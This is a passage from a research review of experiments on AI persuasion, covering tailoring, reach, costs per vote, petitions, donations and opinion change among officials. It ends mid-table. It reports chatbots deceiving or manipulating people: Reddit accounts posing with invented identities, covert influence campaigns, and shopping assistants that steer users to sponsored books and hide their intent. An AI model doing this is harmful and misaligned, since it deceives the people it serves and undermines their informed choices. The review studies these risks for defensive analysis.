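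Another experiment added information that people don't knowingly give. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) passed heart rate and pupil size from a virtual reality headset to a chatbot that argued against the wearer's opinions. Opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had these signals (95% CI 0.06 to 1.07). The experiment had only 24 participants, and the chatbot with the signals was also instructed to work out the person's state and adjust its tone, so the effect of the signals can't be separated from that of the instructions.

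### The arithmetic of targeting

A simple formula shows why tailoring tends to add so little, and what would have to change for it to add more. Suppose that a persuader can choose one of k arguments, all equally persuasive on average. For any particular listener, each argument works somewhat better or worse than its average. The expected gain from choosing with the help of personal data is

gain ≈ ρ × σ × m(k)

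Here σ is the standard deviation of those individual differences, in percentage points. It measures how much people differ in which argument suits them, excluding differences in how easy they are to persuade in general. The correlation ρ measures how well the data predicts which argument suits the listener, from 0 for useless data to 1 for perfect prediction. The last term, m(k), is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two arguments, 1.42 for eight and 2.51 for a hundred.

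Predictions that have a correlation of ρ with the true differences vary less than those differences do, with a standard deviation of ρ × σ. The persuader picks the argument with the highest of k predictions, which is on average m(k) × ρ × σ above the mean.

Nobody has measured the inputs for AI persuasion, so the values in this table are assumptions.

| Assumption | ρ | σ | k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
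| Starting point | 0.3 | 2 pp | 8 | 0.85 pp |
| Data predicts twice as well | 0.6 | 2 pp | 8 | 1.7 pp |
| Listeners differ twice as much | 0.3 | 4 pp | 8 | 1.7 pp |
| A hundred arguments to choose from | 0.3 | 2 pp | 100 | 1.5 pp |
| Perfect prediction | 1 | 2 pp | 8 | 2.8 pp |

The starting values give twice the gain of 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. With the other values unchanged, their result would fit a correlation of about 0.15 or differences between listeners (σ) of only 1 point. Going from 8 arguments to 100 less than doubles the gain. The most important unknown is σ, because it limits the gain even for a persuader who predicts perfectly. If Hackenburg and Margetts are right that the best arguments appeal to nearly everyone, σ is small and no amount of data will help much.

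The formula probably overstates the gain in a long conversation, because it assumes the persuader uses only one argument. It also assumes no argument is better than the others on average. If one is clearly best on average, an AI without personal data will already use it, so having the data will change its choice less often.

### One well-documented official

An attacker trying to persuade a particular minister has a single target, unlike a researcher with thousands of panel members. Three kinds of information about her could matter most.

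The minister's known interests might reveal considerations that apply to almost nobody else. A panel member has no special reason to care that a rail line would save a factory in one town, but the minister might if the town is in her constituency. Arguments could therefore vary far more in how well they suit her than in how well they suit the public, which means a larger σ. Her loyalties could show whose opinion she trusts, such as a former boss or a professional body, and so which sources to cite. The persuader can also use her pending decisions to choose which question to raise and when. The formula leaves out this advantage because it treats the listener and the issue as fixed.

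An attacker can also put much more effort into one person. If a team wrote 20 arguments for one official (m ≈ 1.87), and if ρ were 0.5 and σ were 4 points, tailoring would add 3.7 points. These values are invented and may be too generous. An official who has heard most of the arguments in her field may barely respond to any of them, in which case their effects can't differ much. With a σ of 1 point, the gain would be 0.9 points.

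A minister's public record may also be a poor guide to her reasons. Staff write many of her speeches, and she may have to defend a government policy she opposed in private. A persuader who responds to those speeches could address reasons she doesn't hold, and would have few chances to notice the mistake.

None of the experiments described here tested tailoring on an official or measured whether an AI given a detailed file on a real person changed that person's mind. Estimates of what such a file would add depend on assumed inputs like the ones above.

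### Better arguments and leverage

Knowing that a minister worries about rural hospitals helps a persuader choose evidence that she will find relevant. Personal data can also help someone influence her without improving any argument. For example, someone who knows about her gambling debts can use them to threaten her. That is coercion, and the persuasive effects measured in these experiments don't apply to it.

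The same personal fact can be used as a reason or as leverage. Suppose a decision-maker's brother works for a company bidding for a government contract. An adviser who warns her that the press will notice the connection gives her a reason to step back from the decision. Someone who offers to keep the connection quiet if she approves a rival bid is using it as leverage. Even mentioning a private fact can work as a threat if it lets her know that the speaker has found it out.

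Stolen files and leaked chat histories therefore remain a concern, even though the gains from tailoring are small. An assistant with a memory may collect such material simply because people tell it things. In the Google DeepMind study, participants revealed more about themselves each day, and disclosures rose faster among those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, though this result was also exploratory.

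Data protection protects decision-makers against threats better than against tailored arguments. Keeping a minister's medical and financial records secret makes her harder to threaten, but an AI can still tailor its arguments to her using her public speeches and voting record.

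## Reaching people outside a paid study, officials included

The panel trials pay people to read and reply. A campaign or a foreign agent first has to get people's attention, because even a perfectly tailored argument can't persuade someone who deletes it unread. Getting an official's attention is harder because of their staff.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. A person must receive a message, which takes some attention, before accepting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance.

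### How a 10-point effect shrinks

The average effect on everyone a persuader contacts is

average effect = share who have the conversation × effect on those who have it

The table applies this to a chatbot with a persuasive effect of 10 percentage points.

| Share who have the conversation | Average effect on everyone contacted |
|---|---|
| 95% (roughly a paid study) | 9.5 pp |
| 10% | 1 pp |
| 1% | 0.1 pp |

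If 1% of people talk to a chatbot, making it 50% more persuasive would raise the average effect only from 0.1 to 0.15 points. Getting 3% of people to talk would raise it to 0.3. A sender whom most people ignore therefore gains more from a better way of starting conversations than from a better chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that, in mass persuasion, online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them.

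The formula assumes that people who reply to a stranger respond like panel members, but they may not. Some will already agree with the sender, and others will write one irritated line and stop replying.

### Text messages in the 2026 campaigns

American campaigns have begun to test this on real voters. Before the April 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts hired Convos to build a virtual assistant that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group texted more than 1.1 million voters whom it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded. Deseret News (2026) reports that the conversations took place in less than three weeks.

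If each of those 10,000 conversations had the same 2.1-point effect on vote choice as the pro-Harris chatbot in the 2024 trial by Lin and colleagues, Taylor would have gained about 210 votes. With the largest Canadian effect, 7.2 points, she would have gained about 720. Either number could decide a very close election, but Taylor won easily. The reply count shows that people engaged but is not evidence that anyone changed their vote.

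Another company reports similar numbers. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, quoted by Javaid (2026) in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, says that 5–10% of people respond to a text and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more messages, which works out to 0.5–2% of recipients. His firm sent 2.5 million texts in the first half of 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. These figures come from people who sell the service, so they are unlikely to be too low.

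Campaigns also compete for attention on the same phones. Americans received an estimated 15 billion political texts in 2022, about 50 per phone, according to Washingtonian (2024). A voter in Cleveland told Javaid that she gets up to five a day and can't tell who sends them. Generative AI doesn't solve this problem, because a human usually writes the first text and the AI takes over only after someone replies.

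People pay attention to senders they know. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Voter Turnout* analysed an app that helped people text their friends before the 2018 US midterms, and estimated that the messages raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points (95% CI 1.2 to 15.3). The study did not involve AI, and voting is different from changing one's mind. But the result suggests why someone with no connection to a target might pretend to have one.

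### What a changed vote costs

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of both steps. They first ran two experiments with 10,417 people on Prolific to measure acceptance. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 points, and about 5 of those points remained five weeks later. In the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements on three issues.

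In the first experiment, half of the chatbots claimed to be human and half said that they were AI, and the two groups were equally persuasive. Campaigns in California and North Dakota must disclose in the first message if the recipient is texting with a virtual assistant. On this evidence, such a rule would do little to make the conversation less persuasive, though it might make people less willing to start one.

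The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and counted who did. Their price for a changed vote is the cost of one contact divided by its lasting effect. For the unpaid invitations, a conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents to run the model, and they assumed an effect of 5 points:

3.68 / 0.05 = $74 per vote

The table shows all four of their estimates.

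| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, invitation on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the advertisement, but this depends on how Chen and colleagues adjusted survey results to estimate effects in real life. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisement and did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. They acknowledge both choices.

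Using the median answer reverses the ranking. The advertisement's effect becomes 0.7 points and its price falls to about $7 per vote, far below that of any chatbot method. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its price to between $340 and $530. That probably reduces the chatbot's effect too much, since someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is giving it at least some attention. But the researchers found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than people on Prolific, so some reduction is justified.

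"Vote" is also imprecise, because the 5-point effect was on support for a tuition policy. If the effect were instead the 2.1 points that Lin and colleagues found for vote choice in the United States, the unpaid invitations would cost about $175 per vote.

Chen and colleagues found that 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the same share of 130 million American adults did so, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and, on the researchers' assumptions, 57,000 votes. These estimates may be too high, since a university placed the advertisements and people tend to respond more readily to universities. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes.

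The Meta experiment, the Wisconsin campaign and Vector Political's texts all led to conversations with about 1% of the people contacted. Conversations were counted differently in each case, so the similar rates are partly luck, but 1% is a reasonable starting assumption for unsolicited contact with the public.

Newer models have changed acceptance more than exposure. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots from 2025 raised support for the same tuition policy by about 20 points, compared with 13 for earlier chatbots. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per vote won by a chatbot would fall by about a third. A more persuasive model would still have no effect on the 99% of people who never reply.

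### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion and ask strangers to change their minds. If a comment succeeds, the poster can award it a "delta", named after the Greek letter that stands for change.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum. They used dozens of accounts and read the comments before posting them, according to the programmer Simon Willison (*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The technology news site 404 Media put the number of comments at more than a thousand (*Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). The researchers measured the share of comments that earned a delta, which users award to comments that change their view.

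The researchers compared three kinds of AI comment. The table shows the approximate rates in their draft paper.

| Comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Tailored to traits that another AI had guessed from the poster's history | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| Written in the style of the forum's earlier successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users' comments | 3% |

The draft describes the AI comments as three to six times as persuasive as human ones, but its results don't show that tailoring helped. Tailored and generic comments differed by one point, and the margin of error on that gap would be about 6 points either way if the thousand comments were split evenly among the three groups.

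The comparison with ordinary users is weaker than it looks, because nobody assigned those users to posts at random or paid them to persuade anyone. Some wrote a quick reply, while the researchers could choose among drafts. The AI accounts also made up personal histories. One claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A poster who gave such a comment a delta may have been deferring to the claimed experience instead of the argument. A delta also shows that a poster said her view had changed, but not by how much.

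None of the users had agreed to take part, though the researchers' instructions told the AI that they had given informed consent, as iAfrica reports. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project, which according to The Washington Post (2025) was officially about using AI to reduce polarization. When the researchers finally told the moderators, the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but argued that the topic's importance justified it (eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*). The moderators filed a complaint with the university, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

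The researchers then withdrew the results from publication, and no journal has reviewed them, so the rates above deserve little weight. The finding on detection is better supported. According to the draft, users talked to these accounts for four months without publicly raising the suspicion that AI was writing, even though the forum had active moderators and banned AI comments.

That forum is also an especially favourable place to persuade people, because everyone who posts there has promised to listen. Few officials share an opinion and ask anonymous strangers to argue against it.

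### Covert accounts and their audiences

Governments and companies that run covert influence campaigns also struggle to reach people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine such campaigns that used the company's Claude models, and reports that most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement.

A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It ran some 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. Anthropic found no evidence that the articles spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. It also found no evidence of wider spread for an Istanbul company that ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed at voters in Malaysia. The operations with the widest real audiences used Claude to help produce material, which they distributed through Russian state media that already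 had an audience, including a radio station in the Central African Republic.

Anthropic can see material while people are making it but not after it is published, and it closed some accounts before they could build an audience. Its report therefore probably understates what an undisturbed operation could achieve. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product.

Most of these operations published material and waited for readers. In an Iranian case closer to the persuasion trials, someone cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. The contacts had a reason to reply because they thought they were talking to someone they knew. Stealing a trusted identity could raise the reply rate far above 1%, but Anthropic does not say how many answered or whether anyone changed their mind.

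### Getting past an official's staff

Senior officials seldom see unsolicited messages. Private secretaries manage a minister's letters and diary, and aides read most of a legislator's mail. Judges in many countries are not allowed to discuss a pending case privately with one side. Military commanders do much of their work on networks that outsiders can't reach. A stranger usually has to persuade a junior staff member that a message is worth passing on before the message can influence anyone senior.

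In the best-known field experiment on reaching officials, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators letters like those ordinary constituents send, on issues such as gun control and schools. GPT-3 wrote some of the letters and students wrote the others. Legislators' offices replied to the AI's letters only slightly less often than to the students' (*The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, 2023).

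This shows that a model from 2020 could already write letters that looked worth answering, but not that the letters persuaded anybody. The outcome measured was a reply, and an office can thank a constituent for her views without considering them. In some cases, an aide probably wrote the reply and the legislator never saw the letter.

However, letters can influence a legislator without containing a good argument. If hundreds of them oppose a bill, she may conclude that her voters do too, and fake letters would mislead her. AI already helps legislators collect constituents' views, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*, so she could be reading an AI's summary of letters that another AI wrote.

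Whom the attacker needs makes a large difference. Suppose, as with the public, that each official has a 1% chance of entering a conversation. Someone who needs only one of 200 legislators, and doesn't mind which, has a good chance of getting one:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

A single message to one particular minister has a 1% chance of success. Sending her 200 messages would raise that to 87% only if the attempts were independent, and they aren't. Whatever made her office ignore the first message will probably make it ignore the rest, and it may block the sender. The 1% figure also comes from data on voters and could be far too high for a minister.

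Impersonation is one way to reach officials without going through their staff. In 2025, the FBI warned that people were posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, and that many of the targets were current or former officials. The State Department reported the same year that someone had imitated the secretary of state to contact several foreign ministers. The FBI described the aim as gaining access to personal accounts rather than persuading officials about policy.

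Hackers also take over real accounts. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, which it links to state espionage, that used Claude to run phishing campaigns (messages that trick people into giving up access) against ministries, embassies and defence bodies. The group took over WhatsApp accounts and targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It copied their conversations, and Anthropic reports no attempt to persuade their contacts, but the same access would have let the group write to those contacts under a name they trusted.

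AI-written arguments have also reached officials through people entitled to address them. In one of Anthropic's cases, someone used Claude to ghost-write testimony that a speaker delivered in a session of the United Nations Human Rights Council. The diplomats heard a fixed speech from a person and could not question the chatbot that wrote it. Lobbyists and advocates can do the same openly, and many probably use AI to prepare what they tell ministers.

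### When the official opens the chatbot

These obstacles don't arise if the official starts the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, and some of those people hold high office.

In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said he often used AI tools to get a second opinion. In March 2025, New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. He had asked the chatbot which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses in Britain were so slow to adopt AI. The second question was central to his job, and the answer could have shaped his thinking without anyone trying to persuade him.

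Officials' staff use the tools too. About 20,000 British civil servants took part in a government trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024. If one of them drafts a briefing with Copilot's help, the minister reads the AI's selection of facts under a trusted colleague's name. She may not know a chatbot was involved, and so may have no reason to be on her guard.

These cases, two politicians and one trial, show that some officials use chatbots, but not how common this is or whether the chatbots changed any decisions. How AI advice affects professionals who rely on it is a separate question with its own evidence.

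Almost all officials who consult a chatbot will have the conversation, but it is unclear whether the chatbot has been set up to persuade them of anything. Like the persuaders in the panel trials, an ordinary assistant runs on instructions its user can't see, but its developer normally has no interest in whether a minister builds a particular railway. Someone who wanted to persuade officials this way would have to influence the assistant first.

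AI developers are in the best position to reach people outside a paid study, including officials. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could decide which positions their models will and won't argue for, which would give them influence even if every campaign and government had access to the same models. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can also add its own instructions.

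Outsiders can sometimes get between the user and the model. Anthropic found people who sold discounted access to Claude and secretly passed their customers' messages to a different model to steal login details. But a customer who can't tell which model is answering also can't tell what instructions it has, and a department that lets its staff choose their own AI subscriptions would find it just as hard to tell.

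## From a changed opinion to a costly act

A minister who comes to doubt a weapons programme must still act to cancel it, but most trials of AI persuasion measure only changes in opinion. A few have also measured whether people went on to sign petitions, donate or buy something. Their results suggest that the methods that best change opinions are not the ones that best get people to act.

### Signing a real petition

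In September 2025 and March 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults from Prolific. Each participant received one of eight real petitions at random, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, the treatment of pigs and a fairer voting system. A chatbot with hidden instructions to persuade them to sign then talked to them for about seven minutes, while the control group had an unrelated chat.

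Everyone then had the chance to sign the petition. Participants who said yes went to a separate page, entered their full name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and clicked to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, so politeness is less likely to inflate this result than to inflate survey answers.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in 2025 and by 19.7 points in 2026. The 2026 experiment used some newer models, two new petitions and prompts designed to produce action. Those prompts probably explain only part of the increase, because the effect of a prompt used in both experiments, which told the model to give facts about the issue, also rose from about 12 points to 16.2.

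The 2025 experiment also measured three other acts:

- **Donating.** Participants could give the organization part of a bonus worth between 50p and £4. The conversation raised the share of the bonus they gave by 4.9 points, or about 8p.
- **Clicking.** They could click up to 100 times to earn the organization 3p per click. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty.
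- **Redirecting.** They could send the money they had raised to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, instead of the organization. People who had the persuasive conversation were 11.3 points more likely to leave it where it was.

The effects were largest on the acts that required the least money or effort from participants. However, the chatbots were instructed to get a signature, so any extra donations and clicks were side effects. A chatbot instructed to raise money might have raised more.

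### Opinion and action came apart

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how much they supported the petition before and after the conversation. If some chatbots were simply more persuasive than others, those that raised support most should also have won the most signatures. In 2025, the researchers found almost no correlation (0.05) between gains in support and signatures across 15 combinations of model and prompt. In 2026, they found a correlation of 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

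These correlations are weak evidence that opinion and action are unrelated. With only 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight points, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval of about −0.60 to 0.79. A moderately strong relationship could have gone unnoticed. The correlations also compare groups, not individuals, so people whose opinion rose may still have been more likely to sign.

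The comparison of strategies is better evidence. In 2026, a computer assigned each participant in the treatment group to a chatbot that used one of eight strategies.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Gain in signatures |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Use any of the other seven as it saw fit | +23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Help the listener plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
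| Commitment escalation | Lead her from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Identity labelling | Describe her as someone who acts on her values | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Ask her to imagine how she would feel if she did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Information on impact | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
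| Information on the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | +16.2 pp |

Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign. The 2025 experiment had a similar result. Its issue prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts, but won about as many signatures. In both experiments, the groups that felt they had learned most changed their opinions most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but were no more likely to sign. AI's lead over human persuaders in changing opinions came from the large number of claims it made, which may therefore matter much less for getting people to act.

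Even the worst strategy raised signing by 16.2 points, only 7.5 points less than the best. For opinions, the strongest strategy had more than ten times the effect of the weakest. An attacker who wants people to act may therefore gain little from choosing the right technique, as long as the AI asks them to act.

### People who already agreed

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signatures increased mainly among people who had. A check indicated that this pattern did not arise simply because supporters were already near the top of the opinion scale.

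A simple explanation is that people sign only once their willingness passes some threshold. Someone who moves from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale of support has changed her opinion but is still far from signing, while someone already at 6 may need only a small push, perhaps too small to change her answer on the scale. Political scientists distinguish persuading people who disagree from mobilizing people who already agree.

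Suppose a legislator privately thinks her party's surveillance bill goes too far but plans to vote for it. If a chatbot persuaded her to vote against it, a trial that measured only her opinion of the bill would show no effect. Her expertise would do little to protect her, because she already agrees with the chatbot about the bill. Informed officials' opinions could therefore be as hard to change as most people assume, and a chatbot could still persuade them to act on views they already hold.

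A legislator faces different obstacles from a panel member asked to sign a petition. The panel member may support the petition but not sign it because she has never thought about it or sees little point, and a plan, a pledge or a reminder of her values can help with that. The legislator has probably thought about her vote for weeks, and a plan doesn't remove the threat of losing her party's backing. A chatbot could address that threat directly, for example by telling her what happened to earlier rebels or by suggesting that she abstain, but the petition experiments didn't test arguments of this kind.

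An outsider might not know that she privately agrees, but an AI assistant that she uses to think through her doubts would.

### Giving money away

In the final 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a chatbot whose only goal was to raise money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The chatbot was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

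Compared with the control group, the AI raised the share of the bonus that participants donated by 21.3 percentage points (95% CI 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (95% CI 1.5 to 11.6). In a follow-up several months later, neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision.

Most of the AI's lead came from how much donors gave. People who talked to the AI were 6.0 points more likely to donate than people who talked to a canvasser, and among those who donated, the average donation was 12.9 points higher in the AI group. A vote or a ruling can't vary in size like a donation, so the 6-point difference is more relevant to officials.

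Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, including some its instructions did not mention. The researchers suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so the ratings can't show which technique worked.

Other experiments with small sums found weaker effects. In a study of cancer charities by Caffier and colleagues, participants donated slightly more of a 10-cent bonus after reading AI-written posts than after reading human-written ones. Caffier and colleagues place such donations at the low end of a scale that runs up to long-term volunteering and major personal sacrifice.

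Akbulut and colleagues followed each conversation with two acts, one of which involved money. Compared with their one-sided information cards, the AI had these effects:

- **Public policy.** The AI made people more willing to sign a petition, but not to donate part of a $3 bonus.
- **Investment.** It made people more likely to stake a $1 bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen, but not to ask for a meeting with a financial adviser.
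- **Health supplements.** It changed some people's beliefs, but not whether they would consult a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The investment result doesn't fit a simple rule that the AI has less effect when money is involved. But participants believed the stake might double, so they may have seen investing as an opportunity rather than a sacrifice.

### Choosing and paying

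In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one of about 5,500 books to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
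|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Listing the sponsored books first made little difference to the share of participants who chose one, but instructions to persuade more than doubled it. That share was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning, though the difference could be due to chance.

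The tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book played down the other books, for example by adding caveats or describing them flatly. These tactics arose in the models' responses rather than being assigned, so the association may not be causal. A civil servant who asks an assistant to compare bids could miss this kind of influence even if she checked every claim it made about the winning bid.

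The researchers then offered participants $1 to give up the book they had picked, to test whether they valued it. Depending on the group, 30.3% to 38.7% kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction, because people who had been steered kept their books about as often as everyone else.

Another explanation is that most participants cared little about the book. In a pilot, nearly everyone took $2 instead of a book, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Someone who would trade a book for a dollar has little reason to resist a suggestion about which book to choose. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuading chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The AI strongly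 influenced which book people chose but didn't measurably change whether they would give up a dollar for it.

A school-based trial in China tested a much more expensive choice, HPV vaccination, which most families there pay for themselves. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, 1,294 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 had access to a chatbot for two weeks, and another 1,377 received usual care. By the end, 7.1% of the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others.

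This trial is the best evidence here that a chatbot can lead people to pay a substantial cost. It can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of a two-week reminder, because the comparison group received no equivalent attention. Among parents with the chatbot, 49.1% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the comparison group, so those professionals may have done some of the persuading.

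### From a click to a refusal of orders

The table orders these acts roughly by how demanding they are for the person. Only the effects measured against a control chat on an unrelated topic come from directly comparable study designs, and even those are reported in different units.

| Act | Cost to the person | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a free book | None | 61.2% against 22.4% chose a sponsored book | Search engine |
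| Clicking for charity | A little tedium | +2.3 clicks out of 100 | Unrelated chat |
| Signing a petition | A minute, a name and an email address | +12.8 and +19.7 pp | Unrelated chat |
| Donating from a £1 bonus | Up to £1 | +21.3 pp of the bonus | Unrelated chat |
| Keeping a book instead of $1 | $1 | No significant difference | Search engine |
| Vaccinating a daughter | The price of the vaccine and a clinic visit | 7.1% against 1.8% | Usual care |
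| Voting against one's party | Promotion, or the seat itself | Not tested | |
| Issuing a ruling | Criticism or reversal on appeal | Not tested | |
| Refusing an order | Dismissal or prison | Not tested | |

No study has tested whether a conversation with an AI can lead someone to an act like the last three. Hackenburg and colleagues call the acts in their petition experiments "relatively low-cost". Paying for a daughter's vaccination comes closer, but parents expect their daughter to benefit, while a legislator who defies her party may get nothing in return.

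### Do effects shrink as the cost rises?

The threshold explanation predicts that they do, at least in percentage points. As an invented example, suppose people's willingness to act follows a bell curve and a conversation raises everyone's willingness by 0.3 standard deviations.

| Cost of the act | Would act anyway | Would act after the conversation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 61.8% | 11.8 pp |
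| Moderate | 15.9% | 24.2% | 8.3 pp |
| High | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.2 pp |
| Very high | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.2 pp |

The same push adds far fewer percentage points when hardly anyone is close to acting, but the relative increase is larger, with more than twice as many people acting instead of about a quarter more. The vaccine trial fits this pattern, with the chatbot group only 5.3 points ahead but about four times as likely to have acted. For an attacker who needs only one judge to dissent or one officer to disobey, the relative increase may matter more than the gain in points.

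In the model, the push is equally strong however much a person stands to lose by acting, but it may weaken as the potential loss grows. People who stand to lose something have more reason to look for flaws in an argument, and they may not feel bound by what they tell a machine. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares AI and human callers who asked borrowers to repay overdue loans from a Chinese online lender. Borrowers who owed just under 300 yuan (about $42) generally dealt only with AI callers, while those who owed slightly more moved to human callers within six days. After a month, the share of the overdue amount collected was 9 percentage points lower in the group that dealt with AI callers.

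In a randomized experiment at the same company, the share of borrowers who promised to repay after their first conversation was 21 percentage points lower with an AI caller than with a human. Borrowers who promised an AI were also less likely to keep the promise. The AI callers date from around 2021, before ChatGPT, and a modern model would probably handle the calls better. The experiment didn't include a group that received no calls, so it shows that AI did worse than humans but not whether AI calls had any effect.

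Choi and colleagues suggest that breaking a promise to a machine may feel less wrong than breaking one to a person. A better model would not necessarily change that. Leading people towards a pledge worked well in the petition experiments, but participants could sign minutes later. A minister who tells a chatbot that she will cancel a programme usually has to act days later, after hearing from her officials.

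However, the donation contest produced one of the largest effects in the table even though participants gave up real money, which suggests that the persuader's goal can matter more than a small cost. Cost also affects people less when they have to choose something anyway. The book buyers had to pick a book, so the AI only had to influence which one.

Many official decisions resemble that choice. A judge has to rule for one side, and in a close case either ruling may have about the same consequences for her, however much is at stake for the parties. A procurement officer has to pick a supplier and spends public money rather than her own. Because the stakes of such decisions can fall mostly on other people, they may do little to protect the official from persuasion.

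An official who votes against their party or refuses an order faces a penalty that they could avoid by doing what everyone expects. The penalty therefore makes it easier for an AI to persuade the official to obey than to rebel.

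## How long the effect lasts, and what opposing arguments do to it

Officials rarely make a decision right after a conversation. A minister may read a chatbot's case against a weapons programme in March and decide in June, after hearing from her department, the finance ministry and the manufacturer. Whether the conversation still influences her by then depends on how quickly its effect fades and how opposing arguments change it.

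### The follow-ups side by side

Several teams asked their participants the same questions again weeks or months later. The table gives the retention, which is the share of the immediate effect still present at the follow-up. It covers the 2024 conspiracy trial by Costello and colleagues, the 2025 and 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues.

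| What the conversation changed | Sample | Interval | Immediate effect | At follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
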